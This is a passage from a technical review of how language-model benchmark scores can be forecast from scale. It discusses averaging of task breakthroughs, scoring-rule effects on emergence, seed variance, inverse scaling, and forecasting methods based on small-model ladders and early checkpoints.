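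This makes it hard to judge a forecasting method from one large model. Forecasting that model's scores on 17 tasks gives 17 samples of the errors peculiar to each task, but only one of the error they share. If the loss forecast happens to be right for that model, the average will look more predictable than it is. Gadre and colleagues used three training datasets, which is a better test, though the three runs had the same design.

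### Jumps that add up to a slope

Even without noise or forecasting error, an average can be smoother than its parts. Suppose 100 tasks each jump from 0% to 100% at some scale, and the jumps are spread evenly over five tenfold increases in compute. Twenty tasks jump within each tenfold increase, so the average rises by 20 points each time. A straight line through the average's first two steps predicts the third exactly, even though no single task improves gradually.

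Now suppose the average has reached 40%. The trend implies that 20 of the 60 unsolved tasks will be solved at the next tenfold increase, but it does not show which ones. A forecaster who knows only the trend can give each unsolved task a one-in-three chance, or an expected score of 33%. That forecast is 67 points too low for 20 tasks and 33 points too high for the other 40, so its mean error on the unsolved tasks is 44 points. Its prediction for the average of all 100 tasks, 60%, is correct. A forecast of "no change" would have a smaller mean error on the unsolved tasks, 33 points, but would miss the overall average by 20 points.

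Even if the jumps were not evenly spaced and each fell into one of the five steps at random, the average would still rise by about 20 points a step, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With only 17 tasks, the standard deviation would be almost 10 points, and the curve would look uneven. This is partly why averages over large collections of tasks are smoother.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used the same idea to explain why loss follows a power law. They suppose that a model learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and that each one is either learned or not. Some skills help to predict a large share of text and others a tiny share. If one ranks the skills by how often they are useful, the k-th is useful in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and models learn the most useful skills first. A model that has learned n skills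 still has excess loss wherever a later skill would have helped. Adding up those shares gives

k^(−(α+1)) summed over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

so the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the loss falls as a power law in parameters. With α at 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24% of the excess loss.

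To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network receives a string of 100 bits and must determine whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The positions differ between subtasks, and the tenth most common subtask appears about one twenty-fifth as often as the most common. As the researchers increased the network's size or its training data, the loss on each subtask fell abruptly at its own scale, roughly in order from most to least common, while the mean loss across subtasks followed a smooth power law.

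This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the required structure into the data. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens of real text across the Pythia family of language models, they found that some losses dropped at one scale, but most improved at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several skills at once. If so, some of the smoothing already happens within a single prediction, and a task made of many such predictions can improve without a sudden jump.

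In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked within single training runs for sudden improvements that the overall loss curve hides. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the individual predictions whose loss fell at similar times. The groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. They then split each change in loss by the direction in which the model's parameters had moved, which also revealed the skill of carrying a digit that the plain loss curves had concealed. They found interpretable groups in English text too. These breakthroughs happen over training time rather than between models of different sizes, so they support the averaging argument in the 100-task example more than any claim about scale.

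A smooth average can therefore arise when all the tasks improve gradually or when each jumps at its own scale. These cases cannot be distinguished from the average alone, but other information can help predict which task will improve next. In the artificial problem, a forecaster who knew how common each subtask was could have predicted the order of improvement fairly well. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them, which would let a forecaster predict part of the order.

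### When the average itself bends

An average rises steadily only if the jumps in its tasks are spread out. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 10 jump in each of the five steps except the fourth, when 60 do. After three steps the average is 30%, and a straight line predicts 40% at the next step, but the actual average is 90%. Averaging over 100 tasks doesn't prevent this error, because most of the midpoints (the scales at which the tasks are halfway up) lie close together.

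The same holds for tasks that improve gradually. *EdgeBench* (2026), a collection of 134 day-long tasks for AI agents from ByteDance's Seed team, includes a useful identity for S-curves. It describes scores that rise with working time, but the arithmetic also applies to training scale. Let x be a task's score as a share of its maximum. If x follows an S-curve, it rises at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which is fastest at the halfway point. When all the tasks are equally steep, their average score x̄ rises at a rate proportional to

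x̄(1 − x̄) − V

where V is the variance of x across tasks. If every task is at 50%, V is 0 and the rate is 0.25. If half the tasks are at 10% and half at 90%, the average is also 50%, but V is 0.16 and the rate only 0.09. The average then climbs at little more than a third of the speed, although the individual curves are just as steep.

An average thus rises more gradually when its tasks' midpoints are more spread out, and it looks smoother when it includes more tasks. In the agent data, the error of a single fitted S-curve fell steadily as the researchers averaged more tasks, up to all 134. But their proof that such an average approaches one S-curve of the same form requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and steepness. Otherwise, the average can be smooth and still have a different shape, as with tasks A and B.

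Even an average over many subjects, such as the MMLU score, can jump. Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models had a mean score of 25.9% after 210 billion tokens of training, barely above chance. When they then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens.

The usual version of MMLU lists the options and asks for the letter of the right one. Another version leaves out the list and checks which answer text the model rates as most likely to follow the question. On that version, the 7-billion-parameter models' scores rose steadily during training and reached 37.5%. The models had evidently learned some of the relevant material before they could choose the right letter. A plausible explanation for the jump is that every subject depends on the same skill of matching answers to letters, which would put the subjects' midpoints close together.

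## How scoring rules and real reversals bend a single task's curve

Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models were still scoring at chance on one version of MMLU while they improved steadily on another, so the way researchers score a test can make a curve flat or jagged. A curve can also take these shapes because models may learn a skill suddenly, fail to learn it, or do worse as they get larger. Forecasters can often correct for a known scoring rule, but they need other evidence to predict a sudden change in the model.

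### Answers that must be right in every token

Exact-match scoring gives a point only if the whole answer is identical to the reference. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a fully correct answer is p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
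| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Between the third row and the last, accuracy per token rises by 9 points and the exact-match score by 55.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this effect produces many apparent breakthroughs. If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the model gives the right token a probability of e^(−ℓ), so for an answer of L tokens

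Accuracy ≈ e^(−Lℓ)

The curve rises more sharply when the answer is longer. As Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, errors in real answers are not independent, so the formula is only approximate.

Taking logarithms gives −log(Accuracy) ≈ Lℓ. If ℓ falls as a power law in compute, −log(Accuracy) does too, which is the form of the direct curve Krajewski and colleagues fitted. An exact-match score can therefore rise sharply and still be predictable, if the test can measure the very low scores of small models. A test with 100 questions usually can't, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% has a 90% chance of getting every question wrong.

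Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, exact-match scores jumped for answers with four or five digits. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

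Exact-match scoring explains only part of the best-known example, GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition between two models that differ thirteenfold in size. If each answer has four digits and the errors are independent, the smaller model got 53% of single digits right and the larger one got 95%. By the formula, the loss per digit fell by about 91%. On Kaplan and colleagues' trend, the same increase in parameters would reduce the overall loss by less than 20%, so addition improved much faster than general text prediction.

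### From the probability of an answer to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice tests distort the curve in a different way. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) broke the usual scoring procedure into steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right option.
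2. Convert it into an ordinary probability, out of all the text the model could produce.
3. Divide this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Mark the question as correct if the right option has the largest share.

The first two steps involve only the right option, but the last two also depend on the wrong ones. Suppose that a small model gives the right option a probability of 1.0% and the three wrong ones 0.4%, 0.3% and 0.3%. The right option has 50% of the four options' total probability, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the right option 2.0%, but it gives one wrong option 2.4% and the other two 0.3% each. The right option's share falls to 40%, and the model gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right option twice the probability that the small model did. A 40% share would have been enough if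 the other 60% had been spread evenly over the wrong options.

To see how much each step matters, the 2024 team tested models from five families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), ranging from 70 million to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the right option, but for only about 40% when they used that option's share of the probability. Correlations were lower still for accuracy. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

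They also tried the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The score varies continuously, but it correlated with compute no better than the right option's share did, because it also depends on the wrong options.

These correlations make tasks look less predictable than they are. Accuracy on a single question is either 0 or 1, and averaging over a thousand questions removes much of the random flipping between the two. Some of the data also come from checkpoints of one training run, so the correlations partly reflect training time rather than model size. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that averaging does not simply remove the effect of the wrong options, because a wrong option matters only when it is likely enough to compete with the right one. Two models can give right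 answers the same average probability and still differ in accuracy. But the relation between task loss and accuracy was stable enough for Bhagia and colleagues' two-step forecasts to come fairly close.

A forecaster could try to predict the probability of each wrong option separately. This may be feasible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the 2024 team left such forecasts to future work.

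### The dispute over breakthroughs

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the case for breakthroughs. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. In one of their examples, a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute, and Google's LaMDA models at about 10^23. This fivefold difference shows that the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

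A flat curve can be misleading because scores may still rise at larger scales. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. But Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design, scored above chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

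Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection about scoring. They agreed that exact match can hide gradual progress, but pointed out that breakthroughs also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer. On six BIG-bench tasks with breakthroughs, they found that the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores stayed near chance. This supports the scoring explanation, but they could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

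Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 paper answered that multiple-choice accuracy is also an abrupt measure. Only four of the 39 metrics in BIG-bench showed any of the breakthroughs that Wei had labelled by hand, and more than 92% of those breakthroughs appeared under multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. They also created breakthroughs deliberately, using image classifiers whose accuracy rose smoothly with size. The classifiers' performance appeared to jump when they had to get several images right at once to earn a point.

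The 92% would mean little if those two metrics also accounted for most of the results in BIG-bench. A comparison on LaMDA is better evidence because it scored the same model with a different metric. On tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly. Even so, Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found breakthroughs that persist under continuous measures. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. Eight improved from the start. The other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K) stayed at chance level until the training loss fell to about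 2.2, regardless of the model's size. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the right choice, a continuous measure, began to rise at the same threshold.

The Brier score started to improve earlier, but the models may not have learned anything about the questions, because a model that is only guessing can improve its score by becoming less confident. If it gives 70% to a random one of four options and 10% to each of the others, its expected Brier score is 1.02. If it gives each option 25%, its score is 0.75.

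*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) supports the idea of a loss threshold, using small models trained on an artificial task. The larger of these models needed fewer training examples to learn to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt, but most sizes learned this at about the same loss.

A shared threshold would help forecasters because they can predict loss well. They could find the threshold by training a small model for a long time, then estimate when a large model would cross it. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter run used about one-eighteenth of the compute of their 32-billion-parameter run. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to the team's training text, tokenizer and architecture. The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval may also partly reflect how well models match answers to letters, although that can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, which has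 no answer options.

### When identical training recipes give different results

A task's score can also jump because some training runs learn the task and others do not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size, they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one.

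As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the mean score rose gradually. The most common score jumped when the high-scoring cluster of runs became larger than the low-scoring one. Most scaling studies train one model per size, so their results usually fall near the most common score and show a jump. On a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues could produce either a smooth or an abrupt curve by choosing the seed.

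No run succeeded until the models had at least three layers, or two attention heads per layer (the parts that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on). But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, 80 times for each setting, and trained the resulting models on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into one group that scored near 0% and another that scored 25% or higher. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better. The smaller models' losses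 on MMLU also clustered, but their general training losses did not.

This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. A score near 0% on a four-option test means the model isn't giving valid answers, so the split mainly reflects whether a damaged model relearned the answer format. It does not show that large models trained from scratch would split the same way. Scores varied much less across Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-parameter runs. Large differences between seeds probably occur mainly near the scale at which models first learn a task.

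Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one test, the model had to continue a series of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

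Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. This measure does not depend on wrong options or a pass mark. Copying the later checkpoint's attention patterns into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, which suggests the model had lacked those patterns until then. Their main results use one prompt per task, though they report similar findings with several. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would look flat on a linear axis, so some gradual improvement may have come before the jump.

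### Scores that fall as models grow

In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues began using a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to collect tasks on which larger models do worse. A year later, Wei and colleagues reported that inverse scaling can become U-shaped, with scores that fall as models grow and then recover at larger sizes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) still list both patterns among the irregularities of single tasks, along with the earlier finding that 39% of tasks scale reliably. They conclude that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

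The multiple-choice example above shows how a score can fall while the probability of the right answer rises. If larger models increasingly favour a tempting wrong option on many questions, accuracy on the whole task will decline. Changing the scoring rule would make the curve look better, but larger models would still choose the wrong answer on those questions.

The average score can also fall while successful runs improve. Suppose failed runs score 0%. At a small size, 60% of runs succeed with a mean score of 70%, so the overall mean is 42%. At a medium size, only 40% succeed, with a mean score of 80%, and the overall mean falls to 32%. At a large size, 90% succeed with a mean score of 85%, and the overall mean rises to about 77%. Zhao and colleagues found that, over some ranges of width, larger networks had a lower mean score on their counting task, although the successful runs did not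 get worse.

In their grammar experiment, models had to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a wrong one, based on word order. Models with three layers applied neither rule consistently and mostly scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some learned the wrong rule and scored 0%. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore have seen the score fall by about 70 points as the model grew.

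Training methods can also have opposite effects at different scales. Wei and colleagues' 2022 survey describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but raised those of much larger models. A developer who tested only small models would have rejected the method.

All of this evidence comes from small models or from models several years old. It shows how reversals can happen, but not how common they are in current models.

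### What better measurement can fix

The easiest remedy is to use continuous measures, which reveal progress that exact match and accuracy hide. But people usually need the whole answer to be right, and a partial-credit score does not determine how often that happens. If ten-token answers average 0.5 wrong tokens each and the errors are independent, about 60% of the answers are fully correct. If the errors instead come five at a time in 10% of the answers, the other 90% are fully correct. To predict task success from a continuous measure, a forecaster also has to predict how errors cluster or, on a multiple-choice test, how much probability the model gives the wrong options relative to the right one.

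The measure can also affect which tasks seem to improve first. In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the training records of four models to see whether they learn related tasks in a consistent order. When he ranked tasks by their average score over training, the models agreed slightly more on the order of a task and its components than on the order of unrelated tasks. When he ranked tasks by their steepest rise, the models agreed more on the order of unrelated tasks. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, so an apparent order of learning is unreliable for forecasting unless it holds under several measures.

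Repeated sampling helps when success is rare. With a true success rate of 0.1%, one attempt at each of 100 questions will probably yield no successes. A thousand attempts at each question will yield about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 10% if the successes are spread across many questions. Suppose a model with ten times the compute succeeds 1% of the time. If −log(Accuracy) follows a power law in compute, it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, and the forecast success rates after the next two increases are about 5% and 13%. In a single pass over 100 questions, both small models would probably have scored at or near zero, with no visible trend.

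Such a forecast assumes that the small models are already on the curve that the large one will follow. That assumption fails if the ability appears only below a certain loss. The average success rate can also mislead. If a model succeeds 0.2% of the time on half the questions and never on the rest, its average is 0.1%, but no number of attempts will solve the second half. Sampling measures something different from tests that take the model's most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, the model is right in 40% of samples, but its most likely answer is wrong.

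Training several models with different seeds shows whether a jump is typical or due to luck, but measuring the chance of success takes many runs. If three of ten runs learn a task, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%. Developers can afford to train ten small models, but seldom more than one of the largest size. For a task whose scores form two clusters, even a good forecast might be only a 70% chance that the large model learns the task, and a single run could not show whether 70% was right.

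## Training experiments that predict tasks one at a time

Gadre and colleagues' HellaSwag forecasts, fitted to all six models, missed the error rate by 26% to 82%. The fitting method may have contributed more to these misses than the task did. Several teams have since forecast individual tasks using more small models, different curves or more information about the training run.

Researchers were forecasting scores on single tests before these studies. Hu and colleagues count OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 among the attempts to predict scores directly from the size of a training run. The developers of Llama 3 forecast its ARC-Challenge score in two steps, first predicting the model's loss on the task and then predicting the score from that loss. Bhagia and colleagues applied the same method to eight tasks with less compute.

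### A ladder of small models

The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One has 7 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other has 13 billion and trained on 5 trillion. The 16 small models come in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and Bhagia and colleagues trained each size on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The small models share the targets' architecture and mix of training text. Together they used less than 1% of the compute used to train the two targets.

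For the second step, the researchers fitted each task's S-curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during the 16 runs, whereas Gadre and colleagues had six points. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which keeps the top of the curve near 100% even when no small model scores close to that. This prevents the low ceiling that made the forecast for the average of tasks A and B inaccurate.

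The last two columns of the table show the forecast errors in points. The accuracies are approximate because they come from dividing each published absolute error by the corresponding relative error.

| Task | Questions | Accuracy, largest small model | Accuracy, 7B model | Miss, 7B | Miss, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 36% | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 64% | 82% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
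| PIQA | 1,838 | 77% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 52% | 60% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 64% | 73% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 38% | 49% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 70% | 85% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 40% | 62% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the larger one. Bhagia and colleagues describe the first four tasks as predictable to within 2 points, though the error for HellaSwag on the larger model was slightly higher, at 2.1.

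HellaSwag is the most informative case. Predicting that the score would stay at the level of the largest small model would have missed by about 18 points, and the ladder removed more than nine-tenths of that error. Measured as Gadre and colleagues did, the ladder's misses were roughly 7% and 12% of the rate of wrong answers. The two studies used different models and versions of the test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the earlier error came from the fit.

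The small error on PIQA is less informative because accuracy on that task rose by only about 3 points. On ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, the forecast's error was still about half the naive error. A better method therefore made only some of the tasks predictable.

The same ladder of small models, using 0.45% of the target's compute, gave usable forecasts for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens. Errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA. Shrinking the ladder reduced accuracy more. When the small models used 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute instead of 3.2%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. For a fixed compute budget, making the small models larger improved the forecasts more than training them longer.

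### Where the ladder still missed

A two-step forecast can fail at either step. On ARC-Easy, the predicted task loss of the 7-billion-parameter model was 13.3% off, while converting its true loss into accuracy gave an error of only 4.5%. According to the published coefficients, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by up to 2.3 points on HellaSwag, which has a steep S-curve, but by only about 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA. This is why the accuracy forecast for CommonsenseQA was tolerable even though its loss forecast was 11.7% off, and the accuracy forecast for HellaSwag was good only because its loss forecast was within 0.3%.

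Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande (a test of what a pronoun refers to) out of their set of eight tasks because the loss and accuracy on both fluctuated too much. They still published forecasts for the two tasks, and the final forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 1.8% on BoolQ and 8.9% on WinoGrande. Including them would change the mean relative error only from 5.9% to 5.8%, so the exclusion did not make the method look more accurate. The small error on BoolQ was largely luck, because the loss forecast was 11.4% off and the error in the second step happened to offset this.

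The researchers suggest that large fluctuations in a task's loss across the last ten checkpoints of the largest small model are a warning sign, which a developer can check before training the large model. Across ten tasks, this noise had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step. That correlation depends heavily on WinoGrande, which has both the noisiest loss and by far the largest second-step error. Without it, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The correlation with the error of the complete forecast is also only about 0.32, even with WinoGrande included. Ten tasks are too few to establish how useful the warning sign is, but low noise does not guarantee a good forecast.

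The choice of loss also affects the error. When the researchers replaced task loss with validation loss on C4 web text, the average error fell to about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. For the smaller target, the error on ARC-Challenge fell the most, from 10.4 points to 0.9, while the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.2 to 3.7. The researchers still recommend task loss in general, because C4 may resemble these eight tasks more than it resembles others, and because task loss did better on the two tests with the most questions. The result is a forecast only if the developer chooses the loss for each task before seeing the large model's score.

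They also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account. It converted into accuracy more reliably than task loss did, but the complete forecasts were worse, missing by more than 5 points on average. The values of this loss span a very narrow range. On PIQA, 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy, so even a tiny error in the first step causes a large error in the predicted accuracy.

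The single-step forecasts missed by more than 30 points on average, but they were worse than the two-step forecasts on only four of the eight tasks. On those four, they must have missed by more than 50 points on average, which suggests that the fits failed completely. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the fitted formula did not depend on model size. Such failures are weak evidence against direct prediction in general, which helps reconcile the result with Krajewski and colleagues' success with direct curves.

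Another remedy is to divide a test's questions into groups and fit a separate curve to each group. The questions in a test usually vary in difficulty, so some become solvable at a much smaller scale than others, and a single curve may fit none of them well. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) proposes training a series of models of increasing size and listing each question's scores in order of model size. Questions with similar lists go into the same group. The method chooses the number of groups automatically but sets a minimum group size, which limits the noise in each group's average.

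Grouping items follows the same principle as forecasting tasks A and B separately, but it cannot distinguish between items that every small model fails, because their lists of results are nearly identical.

### Telling models apart

Developers often need a forecast in order to choose, for example between two bodies of training text. For that purpose the exact score matters less than the order of the candidates. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman and colleagues measure how well a benchmark supports such choices by dividing its signal by its noise. The noise, as before, is the standard deviation over a run's last checkpoints divided by the mean score. The signal is the spread between models:

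signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

These scores come from models trained with similar compute on different texts. Suppose such models score between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and the last checkpoints of a run fluctuate around the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is then 0.18, the noise is 0.015, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

The researchers tested the ratio on the DataDecide models, which cover 25 bodies of training text. For each pair of texts, they checked whether the two ranked in the same order with small models (60 million to 750 million parameters) as with 1-billion-parameter models. The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how often the order stayed the same (R² = 0.63), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

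A task whose scores are easy to forecast can be a poor basis for ranking training texts. On HellaSwag, the forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model had a relative error of 1.4%, but ranking texts by the scores of 150-million-parameter models put only 74% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would get 50%. On ARC-Easy, the forecast error was 5.3%, yet ranking by the small models' scores got 93% of pairs right. HellaSwag scores fluctuate little but also differ little between training texts. ARC-Easy scores differ more, so the ranking holds even when the predicted score is wrong.

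Heineman and colleagues also report that some individual tasks are easier to predict than averages over many tasks, and give as examples TriviaQA and Jeopardy, two trivia tests that require an exact short answer. Their figures only partly support this. The relative errors, 2.5% for TriviaQA and 3.5% for Jeopardy, were far lower than the averages for mathematics and code, but higher than the average over the knowledge tasks or over all 30 tasks (2.3%). SocialIQA and PIQA would have been better examples, with errors of 0.4% and 0.5%, although accuracy on PIQA hardly changes with scale.

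Trivia tests did surprisingly well under exact-match scoring. One plausible reason is that each question tests a separate fact, so a trivia test may behave like an average over many small abilities. The answers are also short, which limits the distortion from the scoring rule.

To reduce forecast errors, the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answers. Forecast errors fell on 73% of the benchmarks, and the ranking of training texts improved on 90%. The gains were largest on benchmarks where small models almost always fail. The forecast error dropped from 38.6% to 5.9% on GSM8K and from 23.6% to 1.0% on the coding test MBPP. But it rose from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, and also got much worse on the SQuAD reading test. More importantly, a developer who can predict the loss on MBPP to within 1% still has to work out how many of the model's programs will run.

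Averaging scores over several checkpoints instead of using only the last one also helped, though less, reducing the error on 20 of 30 tasks. For MMLU, keeping only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios gave slightly more reliable orderings than the whole test. Some of the discarded subjects were probably bad measurements. An earlier audit had found 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, and ten of these were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

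### Using the start of the run

Once a large run has begun, its early checkpoints, like small models, provide evidence of how accuracy on each task is developing. Hu and colleagues trained a neural network called NeuNeu to forecast the rest of a run from its beginning. It has 19.5 million parameters and takes three inputs: the accuracies observed so far on one task, the compute used between those observations, and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It outputs five estimates of the accuracy at a chosen later point, ranging from low to high.

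The network was trained on 9,504 accuracy curves from DataDecide, one for each combination of six model sizes, 24 text corpora and 66 tasks. It doesn't assume that accuracy follows an S-curve or power law, so it can learn that accuracy stalls or declines on some tasks if its training examples include such tasks.

The researchers tested the forecasting model by showing it the first 20% of each new training run and comparing its forecasts with the remaining 80%. The runs included those of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a partly different architecture, although the forecasting model had been trained only on runs of models with at most 1 billion. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to each task. When the researchers withheld 13 of the tasks from its training, its error on those tasks was still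 lower than that of S-curves fitted directly to them.

The two methods received different information. The S-curves had the advantage of the true validation loss but were given none of the run's own accuracies. A version of the network given only the accuracies and the compute achieved about 90% of the improvement, so the token probabilities added little. Early accuracy is a strong clue to later accuracy because much of a run's improvement often comes early. The published comparison omits a useful baseline that simply repeats the last observed accuracy. It includes an existing network for extending learning curves of any kind, which was given the same 20% of the run and did about as well as the S-curves. The start of the run is therefore not enough by itself, and training on other language models' runs seems to help.

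The gains differ a lot between tasks. On HellaSwag the error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for the naive forecast of the task's average accuracy. On BoolQ it was 5.3, compared with 7.0. Some tasks remain hard to forecast even with a flexible method and a fifth of the run already observed.

The network's uncertainty estimates were nearly right, as its 80% ranges contained 77.6% of the true accuracies. It correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. However, all 66 tasks are classification tasks, so the results don't cover tests in which a model must write a program or a proof.

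Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also use early checkpoints but look for a better signal than accuracy. They reason that a model that cannot solve a problem may still assign high probability to the right steps in a worked solution. They run the model over solutions from people or stronger models and record, for example, how often the next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. Some of the 80 measures, or proxies, give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain.

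For each task, they choose the proxy whose early values best predict its own slightly later values, and fit a power law between that proxy and accuracy. They tested this on OLMo-3-7B by fitting to the first 80,000 training steps and predicting accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The predictions missed by an average of 2.4 points over ten tasks, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on validation loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

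The proxy's accuracy varied widely between tasks, and it was the best predictor on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag it missed by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for validation loss. But on ARC-Easy it missed by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for validation loss, and on OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact. The predictions were tested on a single run, so it is hard to tell which of the successes would recur.

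From their description of the test, Patel and colleagues also seem to have used the proxy's actual value at the final checkpoint. If so, a real forecast would have to predict that value first. They show separately that this is feasible over shorter distances. On six difficult reasoning tests, the proxies followed power laws closely enough to extrapolate to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of the range the proxy covered during training. They did not forecast accuracy on those tests.

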